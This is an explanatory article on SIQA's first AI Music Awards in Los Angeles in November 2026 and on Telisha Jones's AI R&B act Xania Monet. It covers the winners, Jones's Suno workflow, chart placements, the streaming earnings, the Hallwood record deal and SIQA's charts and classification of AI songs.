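# Xania Monet and the first AI Music Awards, Los Angeles, November 2026

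## What happened at the first AI Music Awards

The AI Music Awards are prizes for songs made wholly or partly with artificial intelligence, and for the acts that release them. The Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA), a company that also compiles charts of AI music, held the first ceremony on Friday 13 November 2026 at the Mayan, a historic concert venue and nightclub in downtown Los Angeles. GioVanni Watson, an actor, writer and dancer, hosted it with Lana Hout, who co-hosts the podcast The AI Chicks. SIQA gave 26 awards, six at a summit of panel discussions on 12 November and 20 at the ceremony the next night. The awards for artist, song and album of the year went to Xania Monet, an R&B singer whose voice and face are synthetic. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, created Monet and writes the lyrics.

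Richwine and Ross (2026) noted in the Reuters article *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators* that AI has had some part in music-making since the 1950s. The acts at the Mayan depend on a much newer kind of software, the music generator, which turns lyrics and a written description, called a prompt, into a finished recording with vocals. Jones uses a music generator called Suno. The prompt might cover tempo, instruments and vocal style, and a user who dislikes the result can change the wording and try again. An AI artist is a named singer or act, such as Monet, whose voice and image come from AI software directed by one or more people.

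SIQA held the awards amid a dispute over AI in music. Record labels have sued AI companies over the use of copyrighted songs, and many musicians fear that AI songs will crowd out human performers. The announcement drew a good deal of mockery. In *IA : les artistes ont désormais leur cérémonie*, a preview from the French radio station Radio FG, Christophe Hubert proposed his own categories, including "theft of the year" and "most talented prompt", but then conceded that rewarding artists who use AI might not be such a bad idea.

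### The winners

The most detailed account of the two days comes from Lawrence (2026), in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards*. Lawrence writes Zinstrel, a newsletter devoted to AI music, and so counts as a friendly witness. These are the main results in that account:

| Award | Winner | Winning work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Artist of the Year | Xania Monet | |
| AI Song of the Year | Xania Monet | "How Was I Supposed to Know?" |
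| AI Album of the Year (at the summit) | Xania Monet | *Unfolded* |
| AI Producer of the Year | DJ Shawn Q | |
| Best AI Collab | DJ Shawn Q and J. Frequency | "No chains left" |
| Best AI R&B Artist | Xania Monet | |
| Best AI R&B Song | Olivia B Moore | "Love Notes" |
| Best AI Hip-Hop Artist | Slime Dot | |
| Best AI Hip-Hop Song | Slime Dot | "Big Slime" |
| Best AI Country Artist | Ava Bently | |
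| Best AI Country Song | Ava Bently | "Back to Tennessee" |
| Best AI Gospel Artist | Aria Blu | |
| Best AI Gospel Song | Sheena Taylor | "I Denounce You Satan" |
| Best AI Rock/Alt Artist | Rebel Redeemed 316 | |
| Best AI Music Video | Solomon Ray | "Seated" |
| Best Human+AI Hybrid Song | Aries Ivory, featuring Eric Bellinger | "Influence" |
| Best AI-Assisted Song | The Second Voice | "Let Me Be" |
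| SIQA Visionary Award | will.i.am | |

The total of 26 is one more than the previews listed. Viply's *Erste AI Music Awards in Los Angeles* (2026), a German celebrity-news item from the day of the show, counted 25 categories and 72 competing music projects, and Radio FG also reported 25 categories. The Visionary Award probably explains the difference. SIQA had advertised it separately, and it looks like an honorary prize added to the 25 contested ones.

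Monet had five nominations and won four, including the three biggest prizes, for artist, song and album. "Sweep" is a fair word for those three wins but slightly generous for the whole ballot, because Moore's "Love Notes" beat Monet to Best AI R&B Song. The three prizes were not all awarded on the same night. Richwine and Ross listed them together as the top awards of Friday's ceremony, but Lawrence placed the album award at Thursday's summit. Lawrence's version is more specific and fits the split of six awards and 20.

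"How Was I Supposed to Know?" is an R&B song and won song of the year, but another act won best R&B song. Separate ballots with different nominees can easily produce that result. It also suggests that the voters, who were AI artists registered with SIQA, did not simply choose Monet in every category where the name appeared. Moore fought back tears during the acceptance speech and thanked "anyone that streamed, followed, reshared, DMed", along with the family waiting at home.

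Slime Dot and Ava Bently each had more nominations than Monet but won fewer awards. Viply listed six nominations for each. Lawrence also gave Bently six but called her the most-nominated act, without mentioning a tie. Each act won the artist and song awards in a single genre.

Slime Dot is a rap and R&B act from Las Vegas with an anonymous maker. According to Viply, the South African edition of *GQ* wrote about Slime Dot in May 2026 as though the rapper were a real woman, and later added a note that she was a digital avatar with an undisclosed human behind her. The songs play on the confusion. One is titled "No Soul", and the line "Nothing is real" recurs. At the Mayan, the music producer Drake Murphy presented the hip-hop song award with the assurance that "the human behind it is real", though the audience could not verify this. The avatar accepted by pre-recorded video.

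The woman behind Ava Bently made music as a child, but an operation in 2017 permanently damaged her vocal cords. She recovered her speech but not her singing voice. A rare heart condition later forced her out of her job, and she returned to music by writing lyrics and using AI programs to supply the voice. In an acceptance speech at the Mayan, Lawrence reported, Bently said that exactly a year earlier she had been in intensive care after major heart surgery, not knowing whether she would survive. Viply described the act as the woman's musical alter ego more than an invented pop figure, which seems right. Bently and Slime Dot both fit the definition of an AI artist, though they have little in common beyond the software.

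DJ Shawn Q won producer of the year and a second award for "No chains left", his collaboration with J. Frequency. He said people had told the pair that a collaboration "might not be possible", and he presented the song as a chance "to prove to you that we are not robots". Monet won four awards, and Slime Dot and Bently won two each, so together with DJ Shawn Q these acts won at least ten of the 26 awards.

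Gospel did well beyond its own two categories. Aria Blu won Best AI Gospel Artist and was also up for song of the year with "God Don't Play About Me". Sheena Taylor performed "I Denounce You Satan" during the show and later won Best AI Gospel Song for it. Best AI Music Video went to "Seated" by Solomon Ray, a gospel act created by Christopher "Topher" Townsend that had already topped Billboard's chart of gospel digital song sales. Accepting the award, Townsend urged other artists to stop treating visuals as an afterthought.

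Gospel's strength at the awards was consistent with its performance on SIQA's charts. In the company's first-quarter report, gospel made up 8.7% of the songs artists submitted and 21.2% of the places on the charts. Artists in other genres also brought religion into their speeches. Rebel Redeemed 316, the rock winner, spoke of writing about addiction and redemption, DJ Shawn Q gave glory to God, and Aria Blu ended an acceptance speech in prayer.

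Two of the awards depended on how much of a song AI had made. SIQA sorts tracks into Fully AI-Generated, AI-Assisted, and Human + AI Hybrid. Its September announcement, *Inaugural AI Music Awards Coming to Los Angeles This November* (2026), gives vocal cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice, as an example of a hybrid. "Let Me Be" by The Second Voice won the AI-assisted award. The hybrid award went to "Influence" by Aries Ivory, an AI artist that belongs to the R&B singer and songwriter Eric Bellinger. Bellinger is also featured on the song, and he accepted the trophy on Aries Ivory's behalf.

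These two categories partly meet a demand Hubert made in the Radio FG preview. He argued that a good ceremony should consider how a song was made as well as how it sounds: how much a person contributed, whether the software's makers had respected the rights in the songs they trained it on, and whether listeners know what they are hearing. SIQA's classes bear on the person's contribution and on what listeners know, but no award in the table concerns the rights in the training songs.

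The best-known name on the list was will.i.am, the rapper and producer of the Black Eyed Peas, who received the first SIQA Visionary Award and accepted it in a video recorded at the summit. Hallwood Media, the music company that signed Monet, also represents him. The AI music world is still small enough that one company had ties to both the act that won the most prestigious competitive awards and the celebrity who received the special award. Lawrence mentioned the connection without suggesting that it influenced either result.

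### Putting an avatar on stage

AI artists cannot physically perform on stage. SIQA's September announcement had promised live numbers "directed by the creators behind" Monet, Moore, Chaisen Hale, EJ Rogers and others. Viply reported plans for a live band, immersive visuals and a worldwide livestream.

Two AI acts were presented as characters alongside live singers. For "Influence", a human performer played Aries Ivory while Bellinger sang live over the track. Lawrence thought Bellinger's vocals were exceptional. For Chaisen Hale, a video of the avatar ran on the screens at the back while John Victor, whom Lawrence called Hale's human counterpart, sang in front of it.

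Moore instead opened "Love Notes" with a poem, then spoke over the track while a dancer acted out the song. At the end she handed out handwritten love notes to people in the crowd. She neither sang nor lip-synced, which spared her the awkwardness of mouthing along to a software-made voice and limited her performance to what she could do in person, the words and the handwriting. Lawrence recommended it as a model for other artists because Moore had put herself into the music without dressing up as her AI persona.

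Dancers carried much of the rest of the show, and Lawrence rated them the high point of the spectacle. Many nominees told Richwine and Ross that they had stories to tell but lacked some of the skills to set them to music, and hoped the awards would show that there are people behind AI songs. The performances matter to the speakers' argument because they can put those people in front of an audience, but they vary greatly in how much they show of those people's part in the recording. The crowd could hear Bellinger's skill as a singer, but couldn't tell from the dancing who had made a track.

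The production was rough. Rain drove the red carpet indoors. Videos started without sound, cues came late, and Watson and Hout had to fill long silences between segments. Someone announced BLASKO as a presenter when BLASKO was not in the room. Timirah James, SIQA's president, spent the night troubleshooting. Lawrence is the only source for these problems, and Richwine and Ross mentioned none of them in their short report. But Lawrence was writing for a newsletter that is enthusiastic about AI music, and so had little reason to invent problems at the genre's first big American event.

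The show had overrun, and a queue was forming outside for the Mayan's regular weekend nightclub. The worst problem came at the end, when the closing music started playing while Jones, the night's biggest winner, was accepting song of the year. She kept speaking, but almost nobody could hear her. It was an ordinary technical failure, and an unlucky one for an event meant to introduce the humans behind the avatars.

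### In what sense the awards were first

SIQA called the event "inaugural", which means only that it was the first in SIQA's own series. Richwine and Ross described it as the first AI Music Awards ceremony in the US. At least two earlier competitions contradict any broader claim to being first.

The older of them is the AI Song Contest, which began in the Netherlands in 2020. According to the contest's *Hilversum 2020* page, the Dutch public broadcasters VPRO and NPO put on the show online after the pandemic forced the cancellation of that year's Eurovision Song Contest, and the European Broadcasting Union supervised the vote. Thirteen entrants took part, and a team called Uncanny Valley won with "Beautiful the World".

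By its sixth edition, the AI Song Contest had its own live awards show. A Brazilian father and son, competing as Genealogy, won with "Revolution" at the Melkweg in Amsterdam on 16 November 2025, as reported in ESCXTRA's *Genealogy from Brazil win the AI Song Contest 2025 in Amsterdam* (2025). The organisers had selected 29 entries, all written with some use of AI and no more than four minutes long. Ten reached the final round, where a jury and a public vote each counted for half the result. The Los Angeles awards at the Mayan took place almost exactly a year after the Amsterdam show, so they were not the first time AI songs won prizes on a stage.

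The other precedent is the Future Sound Awards, which Fanvue, a subscription platform for online creators, launched in July 2025. The organisers billed them as "the first global, mainstream awards, for AI Music". MusicRadar's *And the award for best AI song of the year goes to…* quoted that line and compared the prize to a sporting tournament for athletes who take drugs. BANG Premier's *Whitney Houston inspired winner of world’s first AI awards for music* dropped "global" and "mainstream". The claim to be first needed those qualifiers, given what had happened in Hilversum five years earlier, and it is generous even with them.

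Fanvue's *“The Grammys” for AI Music?* (2025) sets out the rules of a song competition. Anyone over 18 could enter between 1 and 22 July, in any genre or language, but had to make the track in an app from TwoShot, one of the sponsors. That condition alone would have ruled out Monet, whose songs Jones makes with Suno. TwoShot and Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings, checked the entries for copyrighted material, and a match meant disqualification. The judges then awarded up to ten points each for inspiration, process, vocals, lyrics, beat and authenticity, and the organisers combined those scores with the number of listens on a dedicated SoundCloud chart.

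The contest drew more than 500 entries from over 20 countries, BANG Premier reported. The judges included Narcis Marincat, Fanvue's head of AI, and Butterbro, a German producer whose AI-generated song had entered the German charts. First prize, worth $7,000, went to Scott Templeman, a producer in Washington DC who records as Sword For Hire. His "Sweetest Illusion" is a 1990s-style R&B ballad that he composed and produced entirely with AI. The runners-up, Aidan Yagu of Germany and Gallis of the UK, received $1,500 each. An American had already won an international AI music prize with an R&B song more than a year before SIQA's event.

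Marincat and SIQA both wanted respect for AI music, but they disagreed about whether listeners should notice the AI. Marincat said he had looked especially for songs in his contest where it was "almost impossible to tell if AI was used", and that Templeman's had managed it, according to MusicRadar's *I wanted a song Whitney Houston would be proud to sing*. SIQA sells a registry and an app that show listeners what part AI played in a track, and nearly every category in its awards has "AI" in the name.

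The Los Angeles awards have a stronger claim to being new in format than to being first. Both earlier competitions ranked individual songs and chose one overall winner. As is usual at industry awards, SIQA gave separate prizes by genre and role, including awards for albums, producers, videos and whole acts, and some winners already had a public following and a place on Billboard's charts. Marincat had said in 2025 that he hoped the Future Sound Awards would grow into "the Grammys of the AI Music space", but it was SIQA that created an event in that format, with acceptance speeches and music to cut them off.

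## Telisha Jones and the making of Xania Monet

Telisha "Nikki" Jones was 31 when Xania Monet reached the charts in September 2025. She owned a printing business in Olive Branch, Mississippi, according to Songfacts' *Xania Monet*, and wrote poetry as a hobby. AfroTech dated her poems from the age of 24, while TechRadar's *AI musicians may be signing record deals* reported that she had been writing since childhood and grew up singing in church. Both can be true if the songs draw on the later poems.

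Jones had been experimenting with AI for only about four months when CBS interviewed her in early November, according to MadameNoire's *Gayle King Checks Woman Behind Viral AI Artist Xania Monet*, so she probably started around July. She wanted to learn how the tools worked, and she had a stock of poems to try them on. She couldn't afford a studio, a session singer or a producer, according to Barrett Media's *Xania Monet the First AI Artist Just Cracked Radio* (2025), so she used Suno instead. She named the singer Xania, which rhymes with Shania, as Ducrocq explained in *AI Artist Makes Billboard Radio Chart Debut* (2025).

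Jones released a dozen separate tracks in July 2025, according to Kellman's Apple Music biography, *About Xania Monet*. An album of 24 new songs, *Unfolded*, followed on 8 August, and in September she released a seven-track EP, *Pieces Left Behind*, and a single called "Daddy". By a simple count, that is 44 recordings in about three months from someone who had never made a record before. Jones had already done much of the writing in her poems when she opened Suno, which helps to explain the pace.

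Taylor reported in *Meet Xania Monet, the AI artist that just signed a record deal* (2025) that by 18 September, Monet's songs had drawn 9.8 million US streams, more than half of them in the previous week. The act had about 465,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" had reached No. 1 on an R&B sales chart after spreading on TikTok. Hallwood Media had won a bidding contest to sign the act.

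It is unclear how many of those early listeners knew the singer was synthetic. Songfacts claims that Jones wasn't open about it at first, and that record executives grew suspicious when Monet would not appear on a video call or sing for them. It gives no source for this. Songfacts and Jones's publicist both described her CBS interview in November as the moment she revealed herself, but Taylor had publicly named both Jones and Suno seven weeks earlier.

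### From a poem to a recording

*CBS Mornings* broadcast the interview on 5 November 2025 (CBS, 2025). Jones took the presenter, Gayle King, through her method on screen.

Jones starts with a poem. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" draws on the death of her father when she was eight. The lyrics, parts of which can be heard in KQED's *AI-Generated Music Is Here. How Are Artists Adapting?*, deal mainly with the effects of his death years later. In the song, a woman's mother did her best but could not teach her what a father's words feel like. The woman grew up believing every "I love you" and asks how she was meant to "set the bar" for men when no man had ever fought for her.

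Jones pastes the words into Suno and describes the sound she wants. The prompts in the interview were "female voice", "soulful vocals", "slow tempo", "R&B style", "light guitar" and "heavy drums". Suno returns several versions, and Jones adjusts the prompts and generates again until she has one she likes. She sometimes hits refresh many times, according to Stereogum's *Creator Of Billboard-Charting AI Artist Xania Monet Reveals Herself*.

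Those six prompts specify the kind of singer, the speed, the genre and two of the instruments. Suno supplied the melody and chords, and determined which words to stress and where to breathe. Nastia Voynovskaya, the reporter on the KQED programme, contrasted this with a musician who writes the lyrics, composes the tune and instrumental parts, sings, and then edits the result. Jones uses her musical judgement afterwards, when she decides which recordings to reject. Whether this selection makes her the author of the recording is both a legal and an artistic question, but by her own account she didn't compose the tune in any ordinary sense.

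"Lyrics are a hundred percent me, real-life experience," Jones said, in Sithathu's version of the interview in *Telisha 'Nikki' Jones defends AI artist Xania Monet amid industry backlash* (2025). Her manager, Romel Murphy, had earlier given a figure of 90%. The two figures are compatible because Jones was talking about who wrote the lyrics, while Murphy meant that nine-tenths of the stories came from Jones's own life and the rest from friends and the people around her. A few reports added to the confusion. 92Q's *AI Artist Makes Billboard History & Sparks Debate About R&B's Future* credited Jones and Suno jointly with Monet's "voice and lyrics", whereas Voynovskaya reported that Jones writes without any help from AI. The evidence for her sole authorship is her own word and her manager's, though the years of poems and the detail about her father make it easy to believe.

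### "But you can't sing"

King challenged Jones about the voice rather than the lyrics. When Jones said that Monet was an extension of her and so she saw Monet as a real person, King answered, "But you can't sing, so she's not a real person," as Simpson reported in *Xania is an extension of me*. King then brought up singers who had practised for years and were still struggling to be heard. BET's *Gayle King Clocks AI Artist Creator's Tea* covered at length her question of whether Jones hadn't taken a shortcut past all that work.

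"I wouldn't call it a shortcut, because I still put in the work," Jones replied. She called AI a tool and an instrument, and said that anything that challenges what people are used to will provoke a strong reaction.

Jones's answer holds up as a defence of her writing, but King had asked about singing. Writing poems doesn't train a voice, and a poet who can't sing would normally have to find a singer, who would get some of the work and some of the credit. Suno let Jones do without one. But people don't usually fault lyricists for having someone else sing their words, so King's complaint is about presenting Monet as a vocalist when no person learned to sing that way.

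A guest on Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* suggested that Monet's supporters would liken the avatar to Gorillaz, the cartoon band whose real frontman is Damon Albarn. The comparison works for the avatar's face but less well for its voice, since Albarn sings on Gorillaz records.

Jones also told King that Monet receives fan letters. King objected that the people writing them think Monet is real, and Jones replied with her line about Monet being an extension of herself. That explains Jones's relation to the character, but not whether the letter-writers know that Monet isn't a real person.

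The most awkward exchange was about race. King asked whether a Black-sounding AI singer would amount to digital blackface if somebody outside the culture had made it. Jones hesitated. "I mean, if they created it," she began, then said that she was a Black woman and part of the culture, and had come on the programme to let people know that. Simpson reported that Jones did agree people were right to worry about such appropriation. Jones's identity answers the charge against Monet, but somebody outside the culture can type "soulful vocals" into Suno just as easily.

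A clip of "But you can't sing" spread on X, and MadameNoire reported that viewers there applauded King. Jones spoke mildly about her critics throughout. When asked about Kehlani, the R&B singer who had attacked the record deal, she said she still listened to Kehlani's music every day.

Her publicist's press release, which survives as antiMusic's *Xania Monet Reveals Her True Identity As Telisha Nikki Jones* (2025), went further than Jones had, quoting her as saying that Monet "was never meant to compete with anyone". That is hard to reconcile with her manager's plans. Murphy was then seeking a full radio campaign, which would mean competing with other songs for a limited number of slots. AllHipHop's *AI Artist Xania Monet Makes Billboard History* quoted him as saying that the goal was to "hopefully get to No. 1".

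### What it took to get on the charts

Monet did set a record, but a narrower one than some writers reported. Billboard, as quoted by Respers France in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut*, called Monet the first known AI artist to earn enough radio airplay to enter one of its radio charts. Simpson, in *Even Better Than The Real Thing*, called Monet the first AI artist on any Billboard chart, although Billboard had counted at least six AI or AI-assisted acts on its charts in the preceding months. Barrett Media reported that Monet had reached the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, but no Monet song has appeared there.

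The differences between these charts matter a good deal, because Billboard builds them from different things.

| Billboard chart | How Billboard ranks songs | Monet's best position |
|---|---|---|
| Adult R&B Airplay | Plays on adult R&B radio stations | No. 30, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" |
| R&B Digital Song Sales | Paid downloads, R&B only | No. 1, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" |
| Digital Song Sales | Paid downloads, all genres | No. 22, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" |
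| Hot R&B Songs | Streams, airplay and sales combined, R&B only | No. 20, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" |
| Hot Gospel Songs | Streams, airplay and sales combined, gospel only | No. 3, "Let Go, Let God" |
| Hot 100 | Streams, airplay and sales combined, all genres | Did not enter |

The No. 1 on the R&B download chart is the least impressive of these results. Most people now stream music instead of buying downloads, so a modest number of buyers can put a song at the top of a genre. The same song was only No. 22 on Billboard's download chart for all genres.

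Breaking Rust, an AI country act, reached No. 1 on Country Digital Song Sales with only about 3,000 copies sold, according to The AI Musicpreneur, a site for people who want to earn money from AI music. The site called this a "$3,000 investment" that had brought in millions of dollars' worth of publicity. It gave no evidence that anyone had bought the chart position, but at about a dollar a download, someone could do so for about $3,000. None of these reports gives Monet's own sales for the week at No. 1, so the country figure offers only a rough idea of the scale.

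Radio play is harder to get than download sales because a station's programmer has to choose the song, as RouteNote (2026), a music distributor's profile of Monet, pointed out. Synnistry's *The Human Touch Behind AI Artist Xania Monet's Success* reported that Monet's songs got two radio plays in the earliest weeks of tracking. After her label, Hallwood, promoted "How Was I Supposed to Know?" to adult R&B stations, weekly plays rose into the hundreds, and by mid-October the songs had reached more than a million listeners on air. The campaign was well timed, since Monet's streams had dropped 24% in the week after their peak.

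Plays of the song then rose another 28% across 15 reporting stations between 17 and 23 October, AllHipHop reported. That put the song at No. 30 on the chart dated 1 November. Barrett Media counted about 25 stations playing Monet, from groups including Audacy, Saga and iHeart. Murphy says iHeart later took the songs off its stations. The two counts probably differ because some stations play the song but don't count towards the chart.

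Barrett Media also pointed out that No. 30 put Monet ahead of established singers such as Leon Thomas and Ella Mai, though perhaps only for that week and that format. The ticket-search company SeatPick counted radio plays of each act's ten most popular songs over three months, and Neon Music published the totals: 169,832 for Thomas, 116,616 for Kehlani and 1,283 for Monet. Both sets of figures can be right, because an airplay chart ranks individual songs over one week, and a new song on the rise can briefly pass an older one by a far more popular artist.

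Murphy never got the No. 1, as the song entered Adult R&B Airplay at No. 30 and climbed no higher. Its best position on Hot R&B Songs was No. 20, in September, before the radio push had paid off. The *2025 Year End Music Report* (2026) from Luminate, whose data Billboard uses, nevertheless opened its discussion of AI with Monet. That seems reasonable because, although fifteen stations are not many, no radio programmer had faced the choice of whether to play an AI artist a year earlier.

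### How much the streams earned

In the autumn of 2025 several outlets reported that Monet had drawn about 44 million US streams and made about $52,000. 92Q, citing Billboard, called the money revenue, while Barrett Media called it royalties. Simpson wrote that Monet had earned it "for its creator".

Streaming services pay whoever controls the recordings and the songs. The label, the distributor and the manager may each take a share before any of the money reaches Jones. None of the three reports explained what the $52,000 covered, so it can't be taken as her income.

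The reported $52,000 works out at about $1.17 per thousand streams, using the more exact count of 44.4 million in Barrett Media's column. That is suspiciously low. SeatPick also estimated what AI acts had earned on Spotify from their 2025 releases, and Wieduwilt's *Top 10 AI artists by Spotify earnings in 2025* listed the leader, Blow Records, at $157,665 from 45.3 million streams, or $3.48 per thousand. Digital Journal put the runner-up, the parody country act Biscuit Beats, at £67,891 from just under 25 million streams, or £2.72 per thousand. At the Blow Records rate, Monet's streams would have brought in nearly $155,000, about three times the reported sum.

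The most likely explanation for the gap is that somebody estimated the $52,000 in revenue in September and later writers attached it to a newer, much larger count of streams. RouteNote's *AI artist Xania Monet lands $3 million record deal*, written around the time of the signing, reported just over 17 million streams in Monet's first two months. At that count, $52,000 works out to $3.06 per thousand streams, close to SeatPick's rate. This explanation is a guess based on the arithmetic. Part of the gap could also come from streams on free, advertising-funded accounts, for which services pay less, or the $52,000 might be one party's share.

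### The Hallwood contract

Hallwood Media, run by former Interscope executive and former Geffen Records president Neil Jacobson, signed Jones in September 2025. In July, the company had signed imoliver, whom it described as the most-streamed creator on Suno. That earlier deal makes it doubtful that Monet was the first AI-generated artist to get a recording contract, as KQED reported.

Because Xania Monet is an avatar, Jones is the party to the deal and receives the royalties, as the guest on Science Friday explained. Hallwood releases the music under an exclusive licence from a company called TMJInc, according to Spotify credits that RouteNote noted in 2026. The initials suggest that TMJInc belongs to Jones. If it does, she has probably licensed the recordings to Hallwood rather than sold them. Songfacts reports that she kept the rights to her lyrics, which would be consistent with a licence,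 though how much of a Suno recording anyone can own under US law is a separate question.

Most reports got the price wrong, or at least stated it with too much confidence. Taylor's article of 18 September, which drew on Billboard, described offers as high as $3 million before Hallwood closed a "multimillion-dollar" deal, but didn't give the final price. The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media* gave $3 million as the price and credited Billboard. RouteNote reported "up to $3 million". By January, Luminate was referring to "a reported $3 million advance", a more specific claim, since an advance is money a label pays up front and then recovers from the artist's royalties. Lawrence, writing after the awards in November 2026, returned to the more cautious account of a bidding war that reportedly reached $3 million.

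It is unclear whether Jones signed for that sum. "Multimillion" implies at least $2 million, but an unknown share of the money may have depended on later success. None of these reports cites the contract or a figure from Jones or Hallwood.

The bidding reached $3 million without the industry's richest buyers. The Decoder reported that companies belonging to the major labels made no offers because the majors were suing Suno over copyright.

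Streaming to date would not repay an advance of that size. At SeatPick's rate for Blow Records, earning $3 million would take about 860 million streams, before anyone's share was deducted. Monet's whole catalogue had roughly 95 million streams on Spotify by August 2026, according to RouteNote, which would be worth about $330,000 at that rate. Other services, downloads and radio would add something. But if Hallwood paid anything like the reported sum, it was betting on future songs, the value of the Monet name, and Jones repeating her success. In a public statement, which King read out at the end of the CBS interview, Hallwood said that what Jones had done "represents the future of music".

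### After the first rush

Jones released a second album, *The Things I Didn't Say*, on 9 January 2026. All 21 songs are ballads. The album did not bring back the attention of the previous autumn. The Needle Drop's *AI 'artist' Xania Monet debuts on multiple Billboard charts* had reported 1.2 million monthly listeners for Monet around the time of the radio debut. By September 2026, RouteNote found roughly 432,000 on Spotify, a fall of almost two-thirds. That was slightly fewer than in the week when news of the Hallwood deal broke.

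A fall like that is common after a burst of publicity, and 432,000 people a month is still a substantial audience. By August 2026, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" had passed 16 million Spotify streams and "Let Go, Let God" was nearing 13 million. The rest of the catalogue accounted for about two-thirds of the total. Listeners who found one song seem to have gone on to others, even though there were dozens to choose from and the tempo varied little.

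Live performances have been slower to come. Murphy was planning a debut performance in September 2025 and talked of a tour that November. Simpson doubted there would be any shows unless Hallwood came up with something extraordinary. SIQA promised a number directed by Jones at the Mayan, ten months after the second album and more than a year after Murphy first raised the idea of performing live.

On the red carpet that night, Jones told Richwine and Ross that AI music was something "people just have to get used to", and that she didn't expect it to go away soon. Her prize-winning song and album dated from the summer of 2025. She had used Suno to make them from her poems before Hallwood signed her.

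## Who runs the awards and how the winners were chosen

The Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA) is a private company backed by the venture capital firm 1517 Fund. Its name invites comparison with the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, but that is a non-profit membership body. A group of artists, technologists, designers and developers founded SIQA in 2025, according to Interspace Music's *Sonic Intelligence Academy Launches World’s First AI Music Charts*. It looks like a small operation, since the link to its full mid-year data report leads to a page on the code-sharing site GitHub under the username "timirahj", which seems to belong to its president, Timirah James.

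It is unclear how SIQA earns money. Its data reports are free to anyone who signs up, and its September announcement gave no price for registering a song or using its app. In the announcement, SIQA described the awards' sponsors as "a collective of music and tech companies" but named only Deepgram, which supplies voice software to more than 1,300 businesses. A company backed by venture capital usually needs paying customers eventually. SIQA's most likely customers are labels, distributors and streaming services, because it already pitches its registry to them as a way to check where a track came from.

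Independence was one of SIQA's early selling points. In the spring of 2026 The AI Musicpreneur wrote that SIQA had launched its charts with no backing from major labels, streaming platforms or AI companies. By September Deepgram, an AI company, was sponsoring the awards. Deepgram works in speech rather than music, so it had no obvious favourite among the nominees, but SIQA can no longer claim to be fully independent of AI companies.

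### The two charts

SIQA's first products were two weekly charts, the Top 100 AI Songs and the Top 100 AI Covers, which it launched on 30 January 2026. The charts track songs across streaming, video, social media and radio airplay, according to *AI music now has its own “Billboard charts”* (Wieduwilt, 2026). Makers submit their own releases and must disclose which AI tools and models they used and credit what people contributed. They may not use a cloned or simulated voice of a real public figure, living or dead. That ban probably matters most on the covers chart, because a popular kind of AI cover uses a famous singer's cloned voice to perform someone else's song.

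According to Interspace Music, a track must also accurately represent the identity of the artist or performers. This presumably doesn't require the person behind an avatar to reveal who they are, since Slime Dot's maker won two of SIQA's awards anonymously.

Neither account of the launch gave the scoring rules, such as how many video views equal one radio play, so a No. 1 is hard to interpret. The song might have had the most listeners overall or done very well on one heavily weighted platform.

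SIQA's charts also depend on which artists choose to submit, so an AI song could be hugely popular and never appear. Billboard's data supplier, by contrast, receives figures directly from labels, retailers and streaming services every day, according to Luminate's *Methodology FAQs*.

Few makers submit tracks to SIQA. It received 1,551 tracks from 828 artists in its first quarter, when Wieduwilt put AI uploads to services like Deezer at 50,000 tracks a day. In its mid-year report, which covers 1 April to 20 August, SIQA (2026) counted 1,743 submissions from 886 artists. Although the total rose, the average fell from about 172 submissions per chart over nine weekly charts to 87 over 20. Makers may have sent in a backlog of older songs when the charts opened, which would have inflated the early rate.

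SIQA said the music industry went from watching AI music to taking part in it during the same months. Chart results lend some support to this. An artist on Warner Music spent fourteen consecutive weeks at No. 1, and the rappers Tyga and Fenix Flexin also charted.

### Reading the gospel figures

Gospel's strong showing on the charts in the first quarter is easier to judge next to two other genres. The AI Musicpreneur gave these shares:

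| Genre | Share of submissions | Share of chart positions | Positions relative to submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel/Christian | 8.7% | 21.2% | 2.4 times |
| R&B/soul | 31.7% | 41.4% | 1.3 times |
| Hip-hop/rap | 10.9% | 1.0% | 0.1 times |

If every genre had done equally well, gospel would have held about 8.7% of the positions, but it held 2.4 times that. Gospel songs took nine of the top 20 places in each of two weeks. R&B was still much bigger, with 57.1% of the top ten places.

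Gospel's share of submissions counts each song once, but its share of chart positions counts a song again for every week it stays on the chart. The two percentages therefore don't show that a gospel song was 2.4 times as likely to chart as the average submission. Gospel accounted for about 135 submissions. If the chart figure covers all nine editions of the Top 100 AI Songs, gospel held about 191 of the 900 positions. Just 22 songs with long runs could have filled all 191, while the other 113 never charted. The figures could reflect a few long-running hits, broad success for the genre, or something in between.

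The charts also can't explain gospel's success. The AI Musicpreneur suggested that religious listeners are unusually loyal and may worry less about authenticity. That is plausible, but the charts don't show who was listening and include no human gospel singers for comparison. Gospel makers might also have submitted only their best songs while rappers submitted everything.

In *Female-presenting artists lead AI music charts in Q1 2026, SIQA data shows*, Wieduwilt similarly warns that the high share of female-presenting acts on the same charts comes from a small dataset of 1,551 tracks, and that the early adopters of AI music may not be typical. The later data at least suggest that gospel's first-quarter showing wasn't a fluke. By August its share had nearly doubled, and it had overtaken R&B in the top ten.

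### Three classes of AI song

SIQA's definitions of its three classes, which are available in The AI Musicpreneur's *SIQA classification framework*, are not quite what the names suggest.

A song is AI-Assisted if a person fills at least one core creative role and AI fills others. One of SIQA's examples is a human songwriter who uses AI for the production and vocals. Monet's songs fit that description because Jones writes the lyrics. SIQA's definitions therefore put her music in the class with a substantial human contribution, though many news reports call it AI-generated. The AI Musicpreneur applies the definition generously in its index of artists. If the artist wrote the original poem or diary entry, the song counts as AI-Assisted even when ChatGPT arranged the lines and Suno did the rest.

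A Human + AI Hybrid is a song in which artists clone their own voices, such as Imogen Heap's "Aftercare", which reached No. 76 on SIQA's chart. Heap built a vocal model called ai.mogen from recordings made throughout her career and spent hundreds of hours refining its output. Since Heap is a public figure, SIQA's ban on cloned voices must allow artists to clone their own.

In a Fully AI-Generated song, AI creates the melody, lyrics, production and arrangement, while a person prompts, directs and selects. For example, someone might ask a music generator for a sad country song about a lost dog and release the best of the results.

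The name "Hybrid" is misleading because it suggests an even split between person and machine. The definition requires only a cloned voice, so AI may have written the words and music. A hybrid can therefore involve less human writing than an AI-Assisted song, or none.

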